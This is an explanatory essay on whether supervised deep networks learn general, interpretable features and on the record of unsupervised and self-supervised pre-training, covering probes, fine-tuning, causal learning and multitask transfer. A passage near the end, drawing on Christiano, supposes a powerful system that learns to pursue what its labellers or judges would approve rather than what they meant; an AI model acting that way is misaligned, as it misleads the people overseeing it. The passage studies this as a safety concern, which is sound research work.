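# Whether deep supervised learning yields general, interpretable features, and the prospects of unsupervised learning

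## Supervised and unsupervised learning, and what is asked of their features

A deep neural network is a mathematical function made of many layers, each of which turns the list of numbers it receives into another list. How each layer does this depends on adjustable numbers called weights, which a training procedure, rather than a person, sets by working through examples.

In a network that names the object in a photograph, the input x is a list of pixel values and the output is a guess at the label y. The layers in between compute features, which are quantities that nobody specified, such as how strongly a patch resembles an edge or whether something round is near the bottom of the picture. A feature may correspond to a single unit (one number in a layer) or to a direction (a weighted combination of many units). All the features at a given layer make up the representation of the input, written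 φ(x).

Features matter beyond the task that produced them, partly because labels are expensive. People had to label more than a million photographs for ImageNet, the collection used to train many of the best-known image classifiers. If features learned from it also help to recognise rooms or tumours, that labelling is useful for many more tasks. If a person can say what each feature stands for, the network is also easier to understand. Researchers have long hoped for features with both properties, and some have long suspected that labels are a poor thing to learn from. Practice has since moved a long way towards training without hand-made labels, an approach called self-supervised learning. *Representation Learning*, a set of MIT course notes, calls it the dominant paradigm for large-scale models.

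### A feature extractor with a linear classifier on top

A convenient way to write such a network is

f(x) = γᵀφ(x)

where φ is everything up to the last hidden layer and γ is a list of weights, one per feature. The product multiplies each feature by its weight and adds up the results. Suppose φ has three features, a photograph gives them the values 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the weights for "cat" are 2, 1 and −1. The score is 1.8 + 0.7 − 0.4 = 2.1, which the logistic function turns into a probability of about 0.89. A network with a thousand classes has a thousand such lists of weights.

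The classifier γ is weak because it can only draw a flat boundary through the space of features, so it needs a good φ to work. Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, gives the example of a cubic curve in x, which is not a straight line but becomes a linear function when x, x² and x³ are treated as separate features. In older methods people chose such features themselves, whereas a deep network learns them.

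Training on labels adjusts γ and φ together. The correct answer for the cat photograph is 1 and the network gave 0.89, so the error is 0.11. Gradient descent, the usual training procedure, nudges every weight in the direction that reduces the error. In the classifier, each entry of γ changes in proportion to the error times the value of the matching feature, so the weights of features that were active on this photograph increase. Gradient descent also pushes each feature's value up or down in proportion to the error times the feature's weight in γ. On cat pictures, a feature with a large positive weight rises, one with a negative weight falls, and one with a weight near zero hardly moves. Backpropagation (the chain rule, applied layer by layer) carries these pushes down to the earlier layers.

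After training on many labelled examples, classes that no flat boundary could separate in the pixels may be separable by one in the last hidden layer. *Representation Learning*, a chapter of the textbook *Deep Learning* (Goodfellow, Bengio and Courville, 2016), points out that supervised training places no explicit condition on the intermediate features. The procedure does not require them to be general or to match a concept that a person would recognise.

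### Kinds of training, by what the network predicts

In supervised learning the network predicts a label that somebody attached to the input. It models P(y|x), the probability of each label y given the input x.

Unsupervised learning uses only the inputs. Some methods model P(x), the distribution of the inputs. An autoencoder compresses the input through a narrow layer and then reconstructs it, so the narrow layer must keep the information needed for the reconstruction. In an example from MIT, an autoencoder compresses each image of a handwritten digit to two numbers. Images of the same digit end up close together, even though the network was trained without labels.

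Self-supervised learning is unsupervised learning in which the network predicts part of the input or another view of it. For example, it can be trained to fill in a hidden word in a sentence or covered patches of an image. Contrastive learning uses different views of the input. It trains φ to give similar representations to two crops of the same photograph and dissimilar representations to crops of different photographs. Hanada describes each pair as supplying a kind of automatic label, which is 1 if the crops come from one picture and 0 if they come from two. This label can be wrong. Two pictures of handwritten digits show the same digit about a tenth of the time, and the method then pushes apart representations that should be close together.

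Weakly supervised learning trains a model to predict signals that come with the data, such as the captions people write under their pictures. OpenAI's CLIP, for instance, learns to match images with their accompanying text. The method still relies on human input, because people wrote that text, but they did not write it as labels for a classifier.

Around 2020, much of the literature began using "self-supervised" in place of "unsupervised". Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra gave the reasons in Meta AI's *Self-supervised learning* (2021). They called the older term ill-defined and misleading because it suggests learning without supervision, whereas these methods use far more feedback than supervised training does. A rough count supports them, since an ImageNet photograph comes with one label, but if the same photograph is cut into 196 patches and three-quarters of them are hidden, the network has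 147 patches to fill in. The extra feedback is not necessarily more useful, because much of a hidden patch is texture that no later task will need.

The change of name from "unsupervised" to "self-supervised" was never complete. According to *A Survey on Self-supervised Pre-training for Sequential Transfer Learning in Neural Networks* (2020), some authors still call reconstruction methods such as the autoencoder "unsupervised", while MIT treats the autoencoder as a special case of self-supervision. So an older paper on unsupervised learning and a newer one on self-supervised learning may well describe the same thing.

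### Reusing features: the linear probe

Suppose a network has learned to predict y, and someone now wants to predict z. The source task is P(y|x), the target task is P(z|x), and reusing features from the source task on the target task is called transfer. The method that takes the least compute is to freeze φ, discard γ and fit a new linear classifier for z, called a linear probe.

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, trained a separate linear classifier, or probe, on the output of each layer of trained image networks. On ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, a probe for the ImageNet classes misclassified 99% of images from the raw pixels, 94% after the first block of layers and 31% after the last. Each layer computes only from the one before it, so the deeper layers cannot have gained information about the label. Instead, they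 made the existing information easier for a linear classifier to use. Alain and Bengio illustrate this with a photograph of a lion printed next to the raw code of an image file. The code holds more information, but a person could recognize the danger only from the photograph.

A probe can be trained on labels other than the original ones. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) describes a network trained to judge the sentiment of a text, and a probe trained on the network's features to predict parts of speech. This directly tests whether features learned for P(y|x) help with P(z|x). Belinkov also reviews several reasons why it is easy to read too much into a probe's score.

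One problem with probes is the lack of a baseline. Probes recover a surprising amount of information even from networks with random weights, so a score of, for example, 88% means little without running the same probe on an untrained copy of the network. A powerful probe can also memorise its training set. To detect this, John Hewitt and Percy Liang trained the probe on shuffled labels as well as the real ones and reported the difference between the scores.

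A successful probe also does not show that the network uses what the probe found. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) mentions information left over from earlier processing that later layers never use. Belinkov and two colleagues tested this by training networks on data in which a property never varied, so it could not help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the networks' features.

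Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) raise a further doubt in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* They drew cartoon scenes in which they knew the position of every person and animal, and fed them to DINOv3, a self-supervised image model from Meta. A linear probe accounted for 88% of the variance in the positions, a kind of result that people often cite as proof that a model represents space. But when they ran the regression backwards, from positions to features, it accounted for only 18% of the variance in the features. In an untrained copy of the network, the backward figure was 2%, and the forward figure reached 66% once they had tuned the probe. Training clearly raised both figures, but the positions were still only one of many things that could be read from the features, and far from being the main axes of the representation. This hardly matters to someone who only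 wants to predict positions, but it matters a good deal for claims about how the network organises visual information.

A failed probe also does not prove that the information is absent, since the network may encode it in a form that a linear classifier cannot read. Even when the features are linear, a probe can fail because of superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has units. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence of a linear representation.

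### Reusing features: fine-tuning

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and continues training on the target task, with all or part of φ free to change. It usually scores higher than a linear probe. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, compared the two methods on ten datasets and found average accuracies of 85% for fine-tuning and 83% for the linear probe. Fine-tuning can be hard to avoid in specialised fields. *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), for example, describes supervised fine-tuning as essential for reliable clinical performance.

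However, accuracy after fine-tuning reflects both what φ already contained and what the new labels taught it. The fair comparison is with the same network trained from scratch. In one case that Kumar and colleagues cite, a ResNet-50 reached 94% on CIFAR-10, a set of small labelled photographs, without pre-training and 98% after pre-training on unlabelled ImageNet pictures, so the earlier training contributed four percentage points.

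Fine-tuning can also damage good features. When Kumar and colleagues tested on pictures unlike those in the target training set (sketches instead of photographs, for example), the order reversed, with the probe scoring 66% and fine-tuning 59%. They explained why using a simplified network whose layers are all linear, in which each update changes φ only along directions that the training inputs span. The new classifier usually starts from random weights, so it makes large errors, which cause large changes to φ in those directions. Inputs that lie elsewhere keep their old features, and γ no longer fits them.

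The proposed remedy is to fit a linear probe first and then fine-tune, which scored ten points higher than plain fine-tuning on the unfamiliar pictures and one point higher on the familiar ones. But when the pretrained features were weaker, or the test pictures were close to the training ones, plain fine-tuning could beat a linear probe alone on the unfamiliar pictures too.

### Three questions about a feature

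The argument over supervised and unsupervised learning runs together questions that need separate answers:

- Do features learned for P(y|x) help with P(z|x)?
- Can a person say what a feature stands for?
- Does learning without labels do better, either at producing useful features or at producing readable ones?

The slides of the University of Washington's *Representation Learning* list "downstream usability" and "interpretability" as separate desirable properties of a representation, and say that interpretability is not well defined mathematically.

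General features need not be interpretable, and Kumar and colleagues note in passing the algebra that shows why. Applying any rotation matrix U to both the features φ(x) and the classifier weights γ leaves every prediction unchanged, because (Uγ)ᵀ(Uφ(x)) = γᵀφ(x). A linear probe for any other task can also do just as well as before. But each new coordinate is a mixture of the old ones, which makes the representation hard to interpret unit by unit. If one unit responded to whiskers and another to grass, a rotation by 45 degrees leaves two units that each respond to both.

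Alain and Bengio found features that are useful but probably not interpretable. They probed a small network for handwritten digits before training, when its weights were still random. The probe's error fell from 8% on the raw pixels to 2% on the random features. They did not ask anyone to interpret the units, but a random filter has no particular reason to match a concept that a person could name.

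Hanada imagines the opposite case, in which a network trained on badly chosen animal pictures learns to label anything in water a hippo. The feature "water in the background" is very easy to interpret, and it works on the training pictures. But it doesn't help with a new task, telling hippos in pools from cats in pools, because it has the same value for both.

Because interpretability has no agreed definition, researchers measure substitutes for it. They may show a person some inputs that strongly activate a unit, then score how well that person predicts the unit's activation on new inputs. They may measure the overlap between the image regions where a unit is active and the regions where annotators have marked a concept such as "wheel". Or they may switch a unit off or force it on and record how the network's output changes. The overlap score can only detect concepts on the annotators' list.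 Intervention tests whether the network relies on the unit, which Belinkov finds missing from probes, but a unit can have a large effect on the output and still mean nothing to people.

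## Learning without labels from 2006 to 2018: expectations and results

In the early 2000s, adding layers to a neural network often made it worse. Backpropagation could in principle train a network of any depth, but from random starting weights it tended to reach solutions that did poorly on new examples. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2010), in *Why Does Unsupervised Pre-training Help Deep Learning?*, describe the difficulty as circular, because the lower layers have to learn features that suit the upper layers while the upper layers are still learning to use those features. A method published in 2006 addressed this by learning the features without labels, one layer at a time.

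### Pre-training one layer at a time

Hinton, Osindero and Teh (2006), in *A Fast Learning Algorithm for Deep Belief Nets*, built their network from restricted Boltzmann machines. Such a machine has a layer of visible units x, which hold the pixels, and a layer of hidden units h. Every unit is either 0 or 1. Weights W connect each visible unit to each hidden unit, and there are no connections within a layer. The machine gives every combination of x and h a probability:

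P(x, h) ∝ exp(hᵀWx + bᵀx + cᵀh)

The constants b and c make individual units more or less likely to be on. Given a picture, hidden unit i switches on with probability σ(cᵢ + Σⱼ Wᵢⱼxⱼ), where σ is the logistic function, so the hidden units work as a layer of features. The same formula, with the roles of pixels and hidden units exchanged, gives the probability that each pixel is on given the features.

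The procedure runs as follows:

1. Train one machine on the pictures. For each picture, sample the hidden units, reconstruct the picture from them, and sample the hidden units again from the reconstruction. Raise the weight Wᵢⱼ if pixel j and feature i are on together for the real picture, and lower it if they are on together for the reconstruction.
2. Freeze the weights and pass every picture through them. The resulting feature values are the "data" for the next layer.
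3. Train another machine on those values, and repeat for as many layers as desired.
4. Fine-tune all the layers together.

The first step approximately fits P(x) by making real pictures more probable and the machine's own reconstructions less probable. Hinton and his co-authors proved that, for a simplified network with layers of equal size, training each additional layer improves a lower bound on the probability that the whole model assigns to the data.

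Their network for handwritten digits had layers of 500, 500 and 2,000 hidden units. It did use labels: ten label units fed into the top layer, and the network learned to model pictures and labels jointly. It misclassified 1.25% of the 10,000 test digits in MNIST, the standard collection of handwritten digits. The best comparable networks trained by backpropagation alone misclassified 1.5%, and support vector machines, the leading rival method, 1.4%. The network made 25 fewer errors than the best backpropagation networks, but it was of a kind that people had found very hard to train.

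Later researchers simplified the method by copying the pre-trained weights into an ordinary network, adding a classifier on top and fine-tuning everything by backpropagation. Many also replaced the Boltzmann machine with a denoising autoencoder, which sets a random subset of its inputs to zero and learns to restore them.

### Why pre-training helped

Erhan and colleagues ran the simplified recipe on MNIST with one to five hidden layers and up to 400 random starting points per configuration. Without pre-training, error rose beyond two hidden layers, and the five-layer networks failed to train. With pre-training, error fell steadily up to four layers and rose at five. Two-layer networks averaged 1.77% error without pre-training and 1.37% with it. Pre-training and supervised training used the same digits, so the gain did not come from extra images.

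To test whether pre-training helped only by leaving the weights at a more suitable size, the researchers trained networks from new random weights with the same spread of values as the pre-trained ones. The two-layer network's error was 1.69%, so most of the gain from pre-training depended on the specific combination of weights.

Two possible explanations remained. Pre-training might help gradient descent fit the training set better, or it might act as a regulariser, steering training towards solutions that do better on new data even if they fit the training data no better. Most of the MNIST evidence favoured the second explanation. At the same training error, pre-trained networks had a lower test error. An earlier experiment had found that pre-training lowered the training error too, but that experiment had used early stopping. When Erhan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to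 the end, the pre-trained version had the higher training error and the lower test error.

Pre-training also hurt networks with small layers and helped those with large ones. Erhan and colleagues suggest that a small layer can represent only the main ways in which pictures vary, which may include little of what distinguishes one digit from another. A large layer can represent many more, some of which are likely to be useful.

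Pre-training still helped when Erhan and colleagues used a program that generates an almost endless supply of distorted digits. This is hard to explain if pre-training acts as a regulariser, because a regulariser should matter less as the data grow. Some networks received 10 million updates with labels, and others received 2.5 million without labels followed by 7.5 million with them. The pre-trained networks made fewer errors, and in the one-layer case they did so even on the training examples, which is what better optimisation would produce. Erhan and colleagues argued that the starting point matters throughout training, because early updates settle which region of weight space a network ends up in and later ones rarely move it out. However, they used only one random starting point per network in this experiment, and all their data were digits or simple shapes.

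They also examined the features by searching for the input that most strongly activated each unit. In pre-trained networks, units in the first layer responded to strokes, those in the second to parts of digits, and those in the third to whole digits. Without pre-training, the second and third layers were harder to interpret. Learning without labels therefore seemed to give more useful and more interpretable features, although they judged interpretability by eye from a few dozen images.

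### A network that learned to respond to cats

In *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues (2011) trained a nine-layer autoencoder on one frame from each of 10 million YouTube videos, using 1,000 machines for three days. The network had a billion weights, while other large networks of the time had around 10 million. They trained it to reconstruct its input and to keep most groups of neighbouring features inactive for any given picture.

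Le and colleagues then looked for single units that distinguished faces from other things. For each unit, they tried 20 thresholds on a labelled test set and kept the best. The best unit classified 81.7% of the pictures correctly, compared with 64.8% for always answering "no face". They did the same for human bodies and cats. The cat unit, which made the work famous, separated cat faces from other pictures with about 75% accuracy.

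Guessing would again have scored 64.8% for cats, so the cat unit was a real but modest detector. Picking the best of so many units on the test set also inflates the score, but the same search in a copy of the network with random weights found no unit above 66%, so selection explains little of the result. The face unit's accuracy depended partly on faces in the training data. When Le and colleagues removed the frames in which a standard face detector found a face and trained again, the best face unit dropped from 81.7% to 72.5%, about as good as a simple template.

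The network learned the cat unit without labels, but researchers needed labelled pictures of cats to find it. The network had no output marked "cat", and it had a very large number of units, most of which nobody examined.

Le and colleagues also tested whether the features helped with image classification. After fine-tuning on a version of ImageNet with about 22,000 categories, the network reached 15.8% accuracy. The best earlier result they knew of was 9.3%, so they reported a relative improvement of 70%. But the same network reached 13.6% when they trained it from random weights on the labels alone. About two-thirds of the improvement therefore did not depend on unsupervised learning.

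### AlexNet and the end of layer-wise pre-training

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the annual ImageNet competition by a wide margin with a network later known as AlexNet. They trained it from random weights on 1.2 million labelled photographs, with no unsupervised phase. In an interview published in *Unsupervised learning, attention, and other mysteries* (Beyer, 2015), Sutskever said that layer-wise training was extremely popular when he started his doctorate, but that he had come to believe a very large, deep network trained on enough data would "almost necessarily succeed". Krizhevsky's unusually fast code for graphics processors made it possible to train such a network.

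AlexNet also dealt in other ways with the problems that pre-training had eased. Erhan and colleagues used units with a logistic output, whose slope is never more than ¼. Unless large weights compensate, each layer of such units shrinks the error signal passed back through it by a factor of four or more, so five layers shrink it by a factor of about a thousand or more. AlexNet used rectified linear units, which output zero for negative inputs and pass positive ones through unchanged, so an active unit has a slope of 1. It was also regularised by training on cropped and mirrored copies of the photographs and by dropout, which switches off random units during training. These differences probably explain why the benefit that Erhan and colleagues had seen persist through 10 million examples did not carry over to the new networks.

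AlexNet's features were not obviously worse for being learned from labels. In *Unsupervised learning*, Graves and Clancy (2019) describe layers whose features run from edges and textures to wheels and dogs, much the same progression that Erhan and colleagues had credited to pre-training.

### When unlabelled inputs carry information about the label

Unlabelled data can improve a network's predictions only if P(x) contains some information about P(y|x). Erhan and colleagues had said that pre-training works only to the extent that it does. Probability theory doesn't guarantee that P(x) contains any such information, because the joint distribution is P(x)P(y|x), and one can combine any P(x) with any P(y|x).

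The usual way to connect inputs to their labels is the cluster assumption, which is that inputs in the same cluster have the same label. If photographs of cats and dogs form two separate clusters in some feature space, an algorithm can find the clusters from unlabelled photographs, and one or two labels are then enough to identify them. A closely related assumption is that the boundary between classes lies where there are few inputs. If either assumption is wrong, unlabelled data can make a classifier worse. For instance, portraits might cluster by lighting when the label is the person's name.

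In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) proposed that whether unlabelled inputs help depends on whether the inputs cause the labels or the reverse. They assumed that the distribution of a cause carries no information about how the cause produces its effect.

Suppose first that x causes y. For example, x could be the dose of a drug, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and y whether the patient recovers, which happens above some unknown dose t. The distribution of doses is the same whatever t is, so a million more doses without outcomes would not help locate t.

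Now suppose that y causes x. Schölkopf and colleagues' example is handwriting, where a person intends to write a 7 and the intention produces the image. The distribution of images is then a mixture:

P(x) = Σ_y P(y)P(x|y)

Each digit contributes its own distribution of images to the mixture. Separating these distributions using unlabelled images gives P(x|y) and P(y) for every class, and Bayes' rule turns these into P(y|x). Only the names of the classes are missing. This case is called anticausal learning because it predicts the cause (the digit) from its effect (the image).

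To test the rule, they sorted datasets from three published studies by causal direction and compared how much unlabelled data had helped. The results were clearest for regression, where y is a number. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven anticausal datasets (p = 0.0156, the smallest value the test can give with seven datasets) but usually changed it little on the nine causal ones (p = 0.65). The classification results were similar but included few causal datasets, one in one study and three in another. The researchers sorted the datasets by their own judgement, and the lack of significant improvement on nine datasets does not prove that improvement is impossible. *From Statistical to Causal Learning* (2022) reports similar results for language tasks.

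In many real problems, the inputs include both causes and effects of the thing to be predicted. In *Semi-supervised learning, causality, and the conditional cluster assumption*, von Kügelgen, Mey and colleagues (2019) consider predicting a disease from risk factors, which are causes, and symptoms, which are effects. They show that the useful information in unlabelled data is in how the effects vary given the causes. Suppose patients fall into a young group and an old group, and half of each group is sick. Ordinary clustering finds the age groups and predicts the disease no better than chance. Clustering patients by how their symptoms relate to their age could still separate the sick from the healthy. Unlabelled causes can therefore help after all, provided they come with effects. For example, if a cheap blood test is a noisy copy of the diagnosis, learning to predict the test from risk factors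 is nearly the same as learning to predict the disease. *On the Role of Priors in Bayesian Causal Learning* (2025) allows the same exception.

The object in front of the camera causes both the photograph and its label, although in a sense the photograph also causes the label, because an annotator looks at it before writing the label. Schölkopf and colleagues group such common causes with the anticausal cases, so on their account unlabelled photographs should contain information about object labels. The theory does not establish how much information they contain, or whether a method that fits P(x) will put that information into its features.

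### Why good models of pixels had weak features

Arguments for learning from pixels often began by comparing the number of bits in an image with the number in its label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. At 3 bits per value, an illustrative figure for a good compression method, the image takes about 450,000 bits. A label that picks one of 1,000 classes carries at most log₂ 1,000, or about 10 bits. In *Unsupervised Deep Learning*, Graves and Ranzato (2018) calculated that ImageNet has 12.8 million bits of labels and about 500 billion bits of uncompressed pixels, even with the images shrunk to 128 by 128. They also quote LeCun's comparison of intelligence to a cake, in which unsupervised learning is the cake itself, supervised learning is the icing, and reinforcement learning is the cherry.

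The same count also gives a reason to doubt the method. Maximum likelihood, the standard way to fit P(x), rewards a model equally for every bit it saves in encoding the data, but "not all bits are created equal", as Graves and Ranzato put it. Knowing the class of a picture can save at most 10 bits out of 450,000, while predicting the pixels 0.01% better saves 45. A model can therefore gain far more from learning the grain of fur and the smoothness of sky than from learning that the picture shows a cat.

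Even a perfect fit does not guarantee useful features. Many of these models have hidden variables, here written h, which are supposed to describe the content of the picture:

P(x) = ∫ P(x|h)P(h) dh

Huszár points out in *Probabilistic Representation Learning* that maximum likelihood training measures how well P(x) matches the data, but the quality of the features depends on P(h|x), the distribution of the hidden variables h given a picture x. A model could be so flexible that P(x|h) equals the true distribution of pictures for every value of h. It would fit the data as well as any model can, but P(h|x) would be the same for every picture, so h would carry no information about the picture. Another model with the same likelihood could have an h that identifies the object, and maximum likelihood training would not favor it over the first.

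This happened in practice with variational autoencoders, which encode each picture as a random code h. Training penalizes every bit of information in the code, and when the decoder was powerful enough to model pictures by itself, the codes often went unused. Graves and Ranzato explain why with a thought experiment on handwritten digits. Giving the decoder the identity of the digit, one of ten, saves about log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits on the pixels, but putting that identity into the code adds 3.3 bits, so the model gains nothing.

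Weaker decoders and narrow codes avoid this, because information can then pass only through the code. Huszár still leaves open why variational autoencoders find good representations as often as they do. The likelihood alone does not explain it, so the network's design and training must be part of the cause.

Simple autoencoders had a milder version of the same problem. Alberti, Seuret and colleagues (2017), in *A Pitfall of Unsupervised Pre-Training*, trained ten kinds of stacked autoencoder on digits, small photographs and scans of old manuscripts, then trained classifiers on the features. They concluded that reconstruction quality and classification accuracy were unrelated, but their figures show that this depended on the classifier. With a three-layer classifier, better reconstruction went with higher accuracy on all six datasets before fine-tuning, significantly so on four. With a linear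 classifier, the relation mostly disappeared, because training to reconstruct does not reward the network for arranging information in a form that a linear classifier can use.

The autoencoders' features captured the stains on the manuscripts' parchment as well as the writing, and the autoencoders reproduced both. The stains are part of P(x), but they don't help distinguish text from background. After fine-tuning to classify the pixels, the network no longer kept enough information to reproduce the stains.

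### What researchers expected

In 2007 it was reasonable to be optimistic about unsupervised learning. In the conference tutorial *Deep Belief Nets*, Hinton (2007) promised to show how models of unlabelled data could make classification and regression work "much better". By the mid-2010s this had mostly not happened for images or speech, yet researchers were hardly less confident about the long-run prospects. LeCun wrote that everyone in deep learning agreed that "the future is in unsupervised learning", though he accepted that the recent successes in images and speech had all used purely supervised training.

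Sutskever was more puzzled by unsupervised learning, which he called mysterious in the 2015 interview. He said he could not even articulate what people wanted from it. In supervised learning, low error on a large training set implies low error on new data, which is the goal. Unsupervised learning minimises one quantity in the hope of improving another. He did offer a test of success, which was to let a system watch a great deal of YouTube and see whether it learned to recognise objects more accurately than would otherwise be possible. "And we haven't achieved it yet," he said, three years after the cat unit. He was convinced that the explanation was "right under our noses".

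At the end of 2018, Graves and Ranzato still described supervised learning as the dominant paradigm for image classification, speech recognition and translation. The basic difficulty of unsupervised learning, they said, was that the task is undefined, because a network should learn something that helps with many later tasks and nobody can say in advance which. They also wrote that transfer from supervised tasks worked to a degree, but never went as far or as fast as people wanted. Language models were about to change this with the already familiar objective of predicting the next word.

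People concerned with AI safety had a particular reason to care about learning without labels, because a more capable network trained on labels will predict them more accurately, including the labeller's mistakes. Suppose a network is trained to recognise scenes that contain humans. If a shop dummy fools the labeller, the network that best fits the labels will classify it as a human. This is a small problem for "human", but it could be a serious one for "good" or "what this person wants", because a powerful system would then pursue what people would approve of rather than what they meant.

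Many researchers hoped that unsupervised learning would remove the difficulty. A system that learned to model the world from raw data might form the concepts people use, because those concepts are useful for describing the world. It could then have a concept of "human" that does not depend on labels, and people could refer to that concept in instructions. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described this hope in Arbital's *Unsupervised learning and AI control* and advised his colleagues not to rely on it.

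He called it "a very reasonable hypothesis" and counted many AI researchers' belief in it as evidence. He thought that progress in unsupervised learning should make people more optimistic about safety. He also expected that progress to come, including systems that could learn the meaning of a new word very quickly, and his advice was about what to work on in the meantime.

The main reason he gave was that nobody knew what future unsupervised learning would look like, so any specific assumption about its concepts was likely to be wrong. For the hope to hold, the concepts must be precise enough, match human ones, and take a form that people can point to in an instruction. The cat unit shows that a unit can match a human concept without meeting the other conditions, since it was right only about three-quarters of the time and Le and colleagues needed labelled cats to find it. Researchers could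 experiment with existing methods, unlike future ones, and that work would be especially valuable if powerful AI arrived early.

Christiano also argued that labels and rewards would remain important even if unsupervised learning came to dominate. He suggested that a system might learn its representations without labels but still need supervised fine-tuning to do anything useful with them. Developers later trained language models in this order, first pre-training them on text and then training them on human examples and judgements. The worry that a system would learn what its judges will approve therefore remained after the shift to unsupervised learning. Christiano left open the more hopeful possibility that the underlying representations would contain the concepts that people mean.

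## Why features learned for one label might serve another

A photograph's label usually depends on a few properties of the scene, such as the shape and texture of the main object, and other labels depend on some of the same properties. This overlap is why features learned for one label, P(y|x), might help with another, P(z|x). Researchers worked out this argument for small networks in the 1990s and have proved fairly exact versions of it since 2020.

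### The argument and its premises

Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. The labels y and z depend on x only through a modest number of intermediate factors, and y depends on all the factors that z does.
2. A network cannot predict y well without computing the factors that y depends on.
3. The features φ(x) keep those factors in a form that a simple classifier can use.
4. A simple classifier with few inputs can learn from few examples.

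If all of these hold, a few examples labelled with z are enough to learn z. In the usual example, given in the MIT Press textbook *Deep Learning*, many visual categories share edges, shapes and the effects of lighting, so learning some should make others easier to learn.

For the argument to work, φ(x) must contain everything in x that bears on z. Formally, z must be independent of x given φ(x):

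P(z|x) = P(z|φ(x))

Statisticians call such features sufficient for z, meaning that two photographs with the same features have the same probability of each value of z. Training on the source label pushes the network towards the corresponding condition for y, P(y|x) = P(y|φ(x)). The first three premises extend this condition from y to z.

Sufficiency is easy to achieve, because the raw pixels are sufficient for every label. Features are useful when they are sufficient for z and are few enough, and simple enough in form, for a classifier to learn from quickly. No compact set of features can do this for every z. In *Le Cam meets LeCun*, van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) considered features meant to serve any task, and proved that they lose little on the worst task if and only if a decoder can reconstruct x from them with few errors. A representation that discards much of x must therefore do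 badly on some tasks, and whether it transfers to z depends on whether z is one of them.

### An example with four binary factors

Suppose each input x encodes four independent factors a, b, c and d, each equal to 0 or 1 with equal probability. The encoding may be complicated, as it is in pixels, but each of the 16 combinations gives a different x. The source label is the pair (a, b), so there are four classes.

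A network that predicts this label perfectly must give different features to the four classes. Now suppose the target is z = a XOR b, which is 1 when exactly one of a and b is 1. Since z is a function of a and b, the features are enough to determine it. A learner that has these features needs to learn the answer for only four cases, and would need about 8 randomly drawn examples on average to see all four. A learner that treated each of the 16 inputs as a separate case would need about 54 to see them all.

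If the target is z = c instead, features that distinguish only the four source classes are the same whether c is 0 or 1, so even the best classifier using them is right half the time, and more target examples do not help. Learned features might retain c by accident, as the random features in Alain and Bengio's digit network retained information about the digits, but the argument gives no reason to expect this.

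Adding a second source label, (b, c), fixes this. A network that predicts both labels must keep a, b and c. Its features can then also be used to predict a XOR c, although neither source label combined a and c. The table shows the best possible accuracy when the features keep only what the source labels require.

| Target z | Trained on (a, b) | Trained on (a, b) and (b, c) |
|---|---|---|
| a XOR b | 100% | 100% |
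| c | 50% | 100% |
| a XOR c | 50% | 100% |
| d | 50% | 50% |

These figures assume a classifier that can compute any function of the features. A linear probe may not be able to compute XOR. Suppose the features are the two numbers a and b, and the probe outputs 1 when w₁a + w₂b + w₀ is positive. To output 0 on (0, 0) and (1, 1), it needs w₀ < 0 and w₁ + w₂ + w₀ < 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ < 0. To output 1 on (1, 0) and (0, 1), it needs w₁ + w₀ > 0 and w₂ + w₀ > 0, which add up to w₁ + w₂ + 2w₀ > 0. No weights satisfy both, so a linear probe gets at most three of the four cases right.

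The same probe succeeds if the network has one feature for each of the four classes, because XOR is then the sum of the features for (1, 0) and (0, 1). Both networks predict the source label perfectly and differ only in the form of their features. A small nonlinear probe would do equally well on either.

Transfer can also work in one direction and fail in the other. A network trained on y = a XOR b needs to keep only one bit at its last layer, and that bit predicts a no better than chance. But the network had to combine a and b to compute y, so an earlier layer must carry information about them. A probe on that layer could recover a even though a probe on the last layer fails.

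The premise that predicting y well requires the shared factors is perhaps the easiest to violate. If d always equals a in the source training data, a network can learn to predict the label from d and b without ever computing a. Its features will predict a XOR b perfectly on data where d still equals a, but only at chance once a and d vary independently. Hanada's network that labelled anything in water a hippo failed in this way.

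A correlation can also make transfer look better than it is. If c equals a in 90% of cases, features that contain only a and b predict c with 90% accuracy, even though the network has computed nothing specific to c.

Training on the source label sometimes preserves more information than it seems to, because modelling P(y|x) requires more than guessing the most likely y. Suppose y is 1 with probability 0.1 when a = 0. When a = 1, the probability is 0.9 if c = 1 and 0.7 if c = 0. The best guess depends only on a, but the correct probability also depends on c. The training signal for learning c is weak, however, because using a to predict y saves about 0.40 bits per example, and adding c saves only another 0.02.

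### Training one network on several labels

Two labels can share factors without being correlated. In the four-factor example, a and a XOR b are statistically independent, yet computing either requires a. In *Promoting Poor Features to Supervisors*, Caruana and de Sa tested a case like this with a small network. It received two numbers A and B between −5 and 5, each as a ten-digit binary code, and learned from 50 examples to output the logistic function of A + B. They also had the logistic function of A − B, whose correlation with the target was typically below 0.01.

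Supplying this second quantity as an extra input barely changed the average error, which was 0.0647 with it and 0.0648 without it. Training the network to predict it as an extra output reduced the error to 0.0631. To predict either quantity, the network must decode A and B from their binary codes, so the extra output gave it more training on that shared step. The improvement was under 3%, but it was statistically significant over 50 trials, and it cannot come from a direct resemblance between the two labels.

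*Multitask Learning* (Caruana, 1997) used a network with one hidden layer and several outputs, so that every task shared the same features. The main task was to predict steering direction from simulated road images, and the eight extra tasks included locating the road's edges and counting its lanes. Steering error was 16% lower than in the best network trained on the same images for steering alone. Three of the extra tasks did not improve significantly with shared training.

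Caruana trained a neural network to find the pneumonia patients at lowest risk of death, using measurements taken before admission to hospital. His database of 14,199 cases also held 35 laboratory results, but hospitals obtain most of these only after admission, so the network learned to predict them as extra outputs instead of using them as inputs. The patients it ranked as low-risk had 6% to 12% fewer deaths with the extra outputs than without them, depending on how many patients it had to select. The reduction was significant at three of the five thresholds.

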